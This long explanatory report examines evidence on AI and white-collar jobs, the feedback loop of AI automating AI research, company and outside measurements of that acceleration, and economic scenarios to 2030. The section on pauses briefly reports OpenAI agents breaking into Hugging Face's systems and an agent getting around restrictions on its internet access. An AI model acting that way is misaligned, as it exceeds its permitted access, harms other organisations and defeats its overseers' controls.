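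Unemployment figures by occupation also miss people trying to enter an occupation for the first time, because American statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has spent six months looking for a first job as an analyst counts toward total unemployment but not toward unemployment among analysts. If the graduate gives up and works in a café, the statistics count them as an employed café worker.

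### Where do 1.5 million missing jobs come from?

A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, gave a much larger estimate. It estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), that growth would have produced about 33.4 million white-collar jobs by now, compared with the actual total of about 31.9 million.

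About 700,000 of the 1.5 million is an actual decline in white-collar employment since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that would exist if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did before the pandemic.

The estimate is therefore very sensitive to the trend line. If the line started from the actual level at the end of 2019, lowering its growth by only about two-thirds of a percentage point a year would bring it down to today's 31.9 million. Growth could have slowed by that much for reasons unrelated to AI, such as fewer people reaching working age. The choice of years also matters, because 2005 to 2019 includes a deep recession and a long recovery. A line fitted only to the recovery would probably be steeper and make more jobs appear to be missing.

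The 700,000 figure is firmer because it doesn't depend on a trend, but its starting point, April 2023, is a problem. ChatGPT had appeared only five months earlier, so few companies could have reorganised their work around it. April 2023 was also close to the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. The researchers say that the end of that boom and higher interest rates may account for some of the missing jobs.

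Their figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed across the whole economy. That fits the Stanford results, though these industries probably also have a lot of remote work.

### What employers say about AI and jobs

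In an OECD survey in late 2026, 11 percent of employers using AI said they had reduced their workforce over the previous year, and only a fraction of these named AI as a major reason. Employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. According to People Matters, a human-resources publication relaying a Yahoo Finance report, nearly half of the employers that made AI-related cuts said younger workers were affected more, while 9 percent said older or more experienced workers were.

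The survey is good evidence that companies can adopt AI and still grow. It doesn't show that AI made them grow, since expanding companies may have more money and more reason to buy it. AI may also have slowed hiring at companies that grew. An employer that added five people might have added ten without it.

Companies' layoff announcements are less reliable. In an unofficial count, Goldman Sachs attributed 208,000 American corporate job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026 to AI, including 1,200 in the final month. That averages about 5,000 a month in an economy with about 32 million white-collar jobs.

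Executives have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in a layoff. Investors may prefer to hear that a company has become more efficient than that it hired too many people in 2021 or that sales are weak. A company that sells AI can also present its own layoffs as proof that its product works. But public hostility to AI may lead some companies to play down its role.

Even an honest statement that AI caused layoffs can be ambiguous. Microsoft offered buyouts to tens of thousands of employees in autumn 2026. In The New York Times' *AI Was Supposed to Come for Our Jobs*, Ben Casselman suggests that some companies may be spending so much on AI that they need to save money elsewhere. Such layoffs would be due to AI, but no AI system would be doing the work of the people who left. The same spending also creates jobs, and Casselman thinks AI's clearest effect on employment so far is in construction and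 manufacturing, where companies need workers to build data centres and make chips.

### Why slow hiring is hard to detect

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks and 15 percent of them leave each year. If it stops replacing them, it will have about 61 clerks after three years without laying anyone off. Clerks who leave for other jobs won't be unemployed, and the people the insurer would have hired may never know those jobs could have existed.

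American workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, which makes shrinking a workforce by not replacing leavers slower and less noticeable. If the insurer started with 100 clerks and only 5 percent left each year, it would still have about 86 after three years. The change would be most obvious among the youngest, because the existing clerks would grow older and no one new would be hired into junior jobs.

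Comparisons of unemployment like McCrory's could have detected mass layoffs, and they give good reason to think AI had not caused any by mid-2026. They would probably have missed a hiring freeze at the insurer. The ADP records could show the freeze but not its cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see promise in comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. But adopters may already be growing faster than other firms, and if they take customers from their rivals, the job losses will occur at companies that never used AI.

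None of these methods can yet show whether companies are replacing beginners with AI or only delaying hiring. Casselman suggests employers may have paused hiring until they know where the new tools are most useful. If so, hiring of young people should recover as companies gain experience with AI. If AI is replacing young workers, their hiring should stay low or fall further even when the economy is strong.

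The economist Claudia Sahm has asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared. A company that trains fewer beginners saves money immediately but may not run short of experienced staff for ten years.

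## Could AI that improves AI break the historical pattern?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their forecast could be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but the ideas came from people, and companies could hire only so many. If AI also supplied the ideas, each improvement would enlarge the workforce that produces the next one. Most forecasts of superhuman AI within a few years rely on this feedback loop. Forecasters who expect slow diffusion assume the loop will be weak or will change little outside the laboratory.

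### From automated coder to superintelligence

In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its research in three steps. In March 2027, it runs 200,000 copies of an **automated coder** that programs better than any of its engineers. People still decide what to investigate. OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, because coding is just one part of research and experiments still need computing power.

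By September OpenBrain has an **automated researcher**, which also chooses experiments and interprets the results better than people can. Algorithms now improve about fifty times as fast, so the company makes roughly a year's progress every week. Before the end of the year, the automated researcher designs a **superintelligence**.

Automating AI research hardly depends on the rest of the economy adopting AI. An AI company already does its research on its own computers, its staff want to automate it, and no regulator has to approve a new way of running experiments. The company therefore doesn't face most of the barriers that slow down a hospital or an insurer. In AI 2027, the rest of the economy has to adapt only after superintelligence exists, and the superintelligence helps manage the change.

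In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others published a paper on the same feedback loop. According to a summary of the paper, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a few thousand people now do research on the most advanced models, and copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports the paper's estimate that, if nothing blocks the loop, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

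Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The paper also acknowledges that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow the loop or keep it from taking off.

### When would the loop speed up?

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. Software efficiency rises when the same capability takes less computing.

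Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI workforce now supplies that effort twice as fast. Dividing one by the other gives:

Length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1, even though AI is doing all the work. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient.

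| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.7 years |

At *r* = 1.2, doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years. That can't happen in a finite world, so *r* would have to fall eventually. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn such growth into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows how far AI would get before growth slowed.

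In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that *r* is roughly 1, at the boundary. They calculate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs (staff and the computing they use for experiments). They estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year.

The result is sensitive to both figures. Another estimate they cite has efficiency rising tenfold a year, which would put *r* at about 2.1 if inputs still tripled. But inputs may now be growing faster too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency hasn't sped up to match, *r* is lower than 1. We can't tell from the available data which row of the table applies.

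### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues drop the table's assumption that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research AI does. If research effort doubles *k* times for each doubling of efficiency, the ratio becomes 2^(1/*r* − *k*). Progress then speeds up without more people or chips only if *r* × *k* is above 1. They call this speedup self-sustaining acceleration.

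To estimate the second number, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With *r* at 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

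Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, but the condition would require more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. At 9 percent per point, *k* is about 0.56, and each doubling of efficiency would take roughly 35 percent longer than the last unless the company added chips or people.

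Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. They also think the gain per point is rising, so an average over more than a year may understate the loop's current strength. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors similarly say, according to Exame, that an intelligence explosion has not begun but that the newest systems are probably approaching the tipping point.

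In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists, while others use it only for AI research done without human involvement. The economists call their calculation a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments, chips and unfinished automation

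A million AI researchers would still have to share the same computers. Ideas for training a model better have to be tested, and most of a company's research computing goes on such tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing for the final training of its models. If the computing available for experiments limits progress, adding researchers mostly makes each one wait longer to run a test. AI might need fewer experiments if it chose them more carefully, but a study of how well labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

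Some discoveries also work well only in very large models. One study found that software efficiency had improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but by only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability *C* depends on software efficiency *A* and training computing *T*:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

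Progress could also stall because AI is good at improving only part of the system. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45 percent. Making it free would cut the total by half, and AI could reduce it no further. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, because researchers keep observing that agents contribute only the low-hanging fruit.

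Training a large model also takes three months or more, according to Exame. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that economists' models have neglected this "generation time", the time it takes to go around the loop once. Growth can accelerate towards infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. But progress could still be fast with a minimum generation time. If each generation took three months and made software ten times as efficient, software would become 10,000 times as efficient in a year.

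### What AI companies report about their own research

Most of the evidence on how much research AI already does comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff first used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors, and then moved to agents that wrote whole files. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. But as the software evidence showed, a large increase in code can lead to only a small increase in finished work.

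Anthropic's most relevant figure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people providing only high-level supervision. That share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings.

If Claude instantly did the 26 percent of the work it leads and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if Claude also helped people with the remaining 74 percent, or smaller if they had to spend much of their time checking its results.

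OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate a month later that agents succeeded at only 35 percent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its researchers gave them. Some of those tasks had vague instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

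OpenAI's researchers are at least using agents much more. According to a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the value of the median researcher's daily use rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August and $2,400 in October. This shows how useful the researchers think the agents are, but not how much faster the research is going.

Companies report all these figures themselves and choose which ones to publish. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. An AI company might exaggerate its progress to impress investors, or play it down to avoid regulation.

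Tests by outsiders have shown less impressive results. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In that contest, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that people put in about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain. It then had six AI models try to improve the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000. Agents had made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. People had already found most of the easy improvements by March 2026, so further gains were hard to find.

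Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that requires more judgement. They gave agents a budget of a few thousand dollars and questions that other researchers had studied but not yet published, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers, who had been thinking about the questions for months, rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are very few, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, the result is consistent with agents being automated coders but not yet automated researchers.

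### Has progress already doubled in speed?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that AI capabilities are advancing, or that Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than extra chips or other inputs.

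In September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling. By early November, it said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week METR published an investigation based on unusually deep access to the company. According to a summary by the blogger thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Automated research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

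Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

METR's result is the best evidence so far that the loop matters, because outsiders did the analysis and included models that Anthropic had not released. Public models alone show less acceleration, and the bottom of the interval is a gain of only 30 percent. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks before publication, so readers can't check thezvi's statement that METR saw no bottleneck or diminishing returns strong enough to stop further acceleration.

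Doubling the speed of progress also doesn't prove that it will double again. Suppose a company gives its researchers agents that make them twice as productive, and the agents then stop improving. Progress doubles in speed at first, then slows as discoveries become harder. Progress can keep accelerating only if each new generation of agents adds enough research effort to overcome that difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that Anthropic had not met this condition, but their calculation used earlier models, so this may have changed. A second measured doubling that took less time than the first would be much stronger evidence for AI 2027's mechanism than anything published so far.

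### Narayanan's four dimensions of progress

Even a strong loop might not have the consequences that AI 2027 describes. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan distinguishes four things that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any of the others.

**Recursive self-improvement** can mean very different things, so an announcement that an AI had built its successor could describe a small advance or a large one. At one extreme, a company might have a model suggest thousands of small changes to its successor, test them automatically and keep the ones that work. Narayanan calls that glorified hyperparameter search, meaning trial and error with a program's settings, which researchers automated long ago. At the other extreme, AI would have to replace the creativity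 of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI.

He doubts that the loop will produce humanlike AI soon, because nobody has a clear test for creativity that developers could train a model to pass. He offers this as a hypothesis that still needs evidence.

He thinks AI could transform the economy without a self-improvement loop. Existing models would be enough once organisations had adapted to them, and a self-improving model in a laboratory would not speed up that adaptation.

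**Superintelligence**, finally, would run into limits outside the computer. However quickly AI designs a drug, the drug still needs clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. No intelligence could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in today's atmosphere grow into completely different weather. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks resemble weather forecasting, and that people already do them nearly as well as possible.

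He also argues that tools and learning limit what people can do far more than biology does. Someone from the ancient world would think we were superintelligent. If AI makes people more capable, the relevant contest is between people using AI and AI acting alone, and he believes people can make sure they win it.

### How strong are these limits?

Forecasters only need one of the four to make another more likely, even though Narayanan is right that none logically implies another. A loop that began with narrow work, such as making programs faster, could lead to a model that learns new skills from far fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues mention that possibility, although they think AI will probably accelerate in mathematics and software well before messier work. Anthropic has also compared Claude with its researchers on research decisions, which depend more on judgement than on coding.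 Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the models of 2025.

Clinical trials would slow medicine by delaying the first AI-designed treatments, but they wouldn't limit how many arrive at once. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. If AI picked candidates well enough for three in ten to succeed, the same number of trials would produce three times as many treatments, though still after a decade or more. Software, mathematics and chip design have no such waiting period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, which is more plausible for those fields than for medicine.

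The weather example shows that superintelligence would have limits, which few serious forecasters deny. Genewein and colleagues say that it would not be omnipotent. But the chaos that prevents AI from forecasting next year's weather affects people equally, so an AI would not need to overcome it to run a company or an army better than people do.

Narayanan doesn't measure how many tasks are already near their limits, and AI research doesn't seem to be near its limit. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

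Narayanan's argument about people using AI is weakest where people slow the AI down. If a company's agents did a week's work every hour, a person who insisted on understanding each decision would hold them up, and rivals that skipped this step could move faster. Narayanan says a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be dystopian, whether or not the AI behaved well, and that preventing it will take policy and politics.

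### Chips, opponents and pauses

A feedback loop in software would probably still need more hardware. According to Genewein and colleagues, each year in recent years a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing, companies have invested 2.5 times as much, and software has become three times as efficient. Together, these have increased effective computing about 11-fold a year. Without the growth in investment, the increase would be 4.5-fold.

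Investment can't grow at that rate for long unless AI greatly enlarges the economy. Spending that started at 1 percent of national output and grew 2.5-fold a year would exceed all of today's output in about five years. Companies may reach the limits of electricity supply or investors' patience much sooner. But better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this second feedback loop, which runs through the economy, to work more slowly than the one in software.

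New data centres also need land, power connections and local consent. Opposition from residents stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Candidates in November's congressional elections had a reason to take the residents' side. However, companies can often build elsewhere, and the world's supply of AI computing was still doubling about every seven months. Local opposition could make expansion slower and more expensive, but it would have to spread much further to stop the loop.

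AI companies have also paused some of their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

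These pauses show that a safety failure can interrupt even a company in a close race, but they were voluntary, and no rival had to stop at the same time. A pause would also set a company back further if the loop were strong. A company that stops for two weeks today loses about two weeks of progress, but if research were moving ten times as fast, it would lose the equivalent of 20 weeks at today's pace, and its rivals could use that time to overtake it.

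Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors therefore want governments to prepare before the loop gets that far. GovAI lists their proposals, which include auditors inside the leading companies, a limit on how fast capabilities grow and international agreements to slow down together. Such rules could slow AI much more than local protests, but the paper warns that a government could use badly designed rules to restrain every company except its favourite.

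## How large do economic models say the effect could be?

Economists' estimates of what AI will add to output range from less than 1 percent over a decade to growth that keeps accelerating until it reaches physical limits. Most of that range fits the evidence on jobs and output so far. Models make the disagreement easier to examine because economists must state how much work they think AI can do, how widely people will use it, and what might hold back the rest of the economy.

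### Acemoglu's estimate, then and now

The best-known low estimate is in Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu relied on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 that links a saving in one part of an economy to productivity in the whole. If milling flour accounts for 1 percent of output and becomes 20 percent cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.2 percent. For AI, the rule is:

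Gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu counted about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI and expected firms to find it worth using on about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early trials suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27 percent. Labour made up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving was about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 of a percentage point a year.

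The low estimates were a defensible reading of the evidence in 2024, but that evidence came from early chatbots. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* points out that these estimates consider only models of about GPT-4's generation, not later ones.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, split the same rule into parts that researchers can measure separately:

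Gain in total factor productivity ≈ *s* × *m* × *d* × *a*

Here *s* is labour's share of national income (0.6), *m* is the share of people's work that AI can affect, *d* is the share of that work people actually do with AI, and *a* is the cost saving when they do. For mid-2026 they set *m* at 0.14, the average observed exposure in Anthropic's records. They set *d* at 0.10, well below the share of firms that report using AI, because those firms use it for only a few tasks and some of the time. Field trials and leading firms suggest that *a* is between 0.30 and 0.45. These values are natural logarithms, so 0.35 means a cost reduction of about 30 percent.

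The first row of the table uses the figures for mid-2026. The other two rows are ten-year calculations like Acemoglu's and assume that people will eventually use AI for half of the work it suits.

| Case | *m* | *d* | *a* | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.3% |
| Same abilities, much wider use | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.5% |
| Better models, much wider use | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 3.2% |

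On these inputs, AI had already raised productivity by 0.3 percent by mid-2026, which is nearly half of the gain Acemoglu estimated for ten years but too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations. The ten-year gain would be two to five times Acemoglu's. Almost all of the increase comes from using AI for more work, because the saving per task has hardly changed since 2024. The last two rows assume that people use AI for half of the suitable work, which is a guess, but even a quarter would give 0.7 and 1.6 percent.

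These results are all still modest. A gain of 3.2 percent over ten years adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, which Korinek and colleagues expect to be 1 percent a year without AI. The rule is also an approximation that works best for small changes, so it can't show what happens when AI makes some work almost free while the rest stays as slow as before.

### Why the slowest task matters so much

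In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model an economy in which producing anything takes many different tasks, and more of one is a poor replacement for another. As machines take over more of the tasks, growth comes to be limited by the ones that improve slowly.

Suppose building houses consists of two equally important tasks, designing them and putting them up. If the tasks substitute poorly for each other, output can be the harmonic mean of the two:

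*Y* = 2 / (1/*D* + 1/*B*)

*D* is the amount of design work and *B* is the amount of building work. Both start at 1, so output, *Y*, is also 1. If AI makes design ten times as productive, output rises to 2 / (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. Even unlimited design would only double output, because the building crews would be no faster than before. If designs could replace bricklaying, the tenfold gain in design would raise output to the ordinary average of 10 and 1, which is 5.5.

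The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The estimate from software projects, 0.25, implies an even tighter bottleneck.

Spending also moves towards the slow task. At first, design and building each take half of the money. After the tenfold gain in design, building takes 91 percent, because design has become much cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar future in which AI stays a tool, limited by the scarce human thinking it still needs. In that future, inequality rises at first and later falls back towards its old level.

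The example assumes that designers stay in design. If they could retrain as builders at no cost, about half of them would move after the tenfold gain, and output would rise to 2.3 times its original level instead of 1.8 times. With unlimited free design, everyone would build and output would rise fourfold. The bottleneck therefore limits output more when it is harder for people to change jobs.

### Three paths to 2030

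*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* uses one model of the American economy to cover most of the range of published estimates. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory wrote it for Anthropic's research institute, which published it in September 2026. Jones co-wrote the bottleneck model, and the new model also sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.5.

The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations and everyone else. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of American workers and include management, sales, office jobs, teaching and medicine. AI directly affects only the tasks in these occupations, which it either automates or helps workers do. It affects other workers, such as electricians and cooks, through prices and the job market. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to search for new ones, mostly in the other group, where they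 are at a disadvantage.

Korinek and colleagues start every scenario from the same mid-2026 figures and then choose different values for 2030.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work, compared with no AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
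| Share of AI's work that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

The extreme scenario's assumptions about AI's ability are less extreme than its name suggests. Its figure of 50 percent is near the top of the range that Eloundou and colleagues considered feasible when they rated early language models. Estimates from conversations with Claude put the gain on each task at about fivefold, more than double the scenario's assumption, though trials have found much smaller gains.

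The assumption about use requires a much bigger change, from 10 to 60 percent of the suitable work in three and a half years. If the share of businesses using AI keeps growing by half a percentage point a month, it will roughly double by 2030. If use within each firm stayed the same, that would take *d* to about 20 percent, which is the modest scenario. Firms are also using AI more intensively, so 20 percent is probably too low, but the Census figures show no sign yet of a rise to 60 percent.

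| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
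| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

**In the modest scenario**, AI gives the economy about ten extra months of ordinary growth by 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can change the assumptions, compares this effect to the internet's and says it would be hard to see in national statistics. AI raises total factor productivity by 0.7 percent, almost exactly Acemoglu's figure, but in about half the time.

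In *How AI might reshape the economy*, Brown (2026) compares **the substantial scenario** to the internet and electricity arriving at once. In it, the economy grows faster than the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The result is close to forecasts that banks and consultants published in 2023. Yet unemployment is 4.6 percent, only slightly above the 4.2 percent recorded in June 2026. Office work could therefore change greatly without much change in the headline unemployment rate.

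**The extreme scenario** has no precedent. If growth of 15.4 percent a year continued, income per person would double about every five years, compared with every 35 years over the past century. According to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*, Anthropic says this path would probably require self-improving AI and very rapid adoption.

### Where the extra output comes from, and who gets it

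In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of all work, and total factor productivity rises by about 3 percent. GDP rises by more than 8 percent because automation also requires more capital, such as chips and data centres. The capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would be without AI, which adds about five percentage points to GDP. Local opposition to data centres could therefore reduce the gain considerably.

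The harmonic mean explains why wages outside cognitive work rise so much in the extreme scenario. If AI makes designs and planning applications cheap, more construction projects can start, and they all need builders. But AI has taken over nearly half of cognitive workers' work, so their wages are slightly lower in 2030 than in mid-2026, even before counting the people without jobs.

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Their share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy grows by a third. The owners of capital receive the whole gain, and their income rises by 81 percent. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government could restore cognitive workers' income by transferring about 9 percent of GDP to them, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. The transfer would cost roughly as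 much as Social Security and Medicare combined, and the economists add that no government has ever compensated people for technological change on that scale.

These results depend heavily on **how easily the economy can add capital**. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the return on capital. In their extreme scenario, GDP is then 32 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage is 10 percent higher. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent, GDP would be 21 percent higher and the average wage 9 percent lower. If investors would supply any amount of capital at today's return, GDP would be 43 percent higher and the average wage 30 percent higher. Economists would therefore need better evidence on how capital responds to returns before they could use the model to predict whether AI would raise or lower the average wage.

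Unemployment depends on how quickly wages fall, and economists disagree about how quickly that would happen. Korinek and colleagues assume that the gap between actual cognitive wages and the level that would employ everyone halves each year. With fully flexible wages, cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would earn 42 percent less than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. With very rigid wages, they would earn 3 percent more, but 24 percent would be unemployed. The 17.9 percent figure falls within that range. The loss is large in either case, and the wage assumption mainly determines whether it is spread across many workers or concentrated on fewer.

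A footnote in the paper describes what may be the worst combination for workers. AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it automates as much and creates as few new tasks as in the extreme scenario, and capital is hard to add. GDP rises by 7 percent, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have called this "so-so" automation, meaning technology good enough to replace people but not to make the economy much richer.

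### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions, and they assign no probabilities to them. The middle scenario is therefore not a best guess, and the three scenarios are not necessarily equally likely.

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates output only from what the economy can produce and ignores whether people can afford to buy it. Office workers who lost their jobs would spend less, and shops and restaurants might then lay off staff too. The government or the central bank could offset some of this, but the model leaves them out. It also leaves out recessions, financial crises, political backlash and catastrophic accidents.

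In the model, all workers within a group earn the same wage, so a laid-off accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay. Real workers who change occupation after losing a job usually earn less. The model may therefore understate how much the transition hurts workers, even where it shows high unemployment.

Other omissions make the effects look too small. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. They also find that AI adds very little by speeding up research. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, because new ideas take decades to accumulate and research still needs physical experiments. But Korinek and colleagues choose AI's abilities in advance, so research in their model never improves AI itself. The small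 figure is therefore not evidence against the feedback loop in AI research. They say the figure is probably a lower bound.

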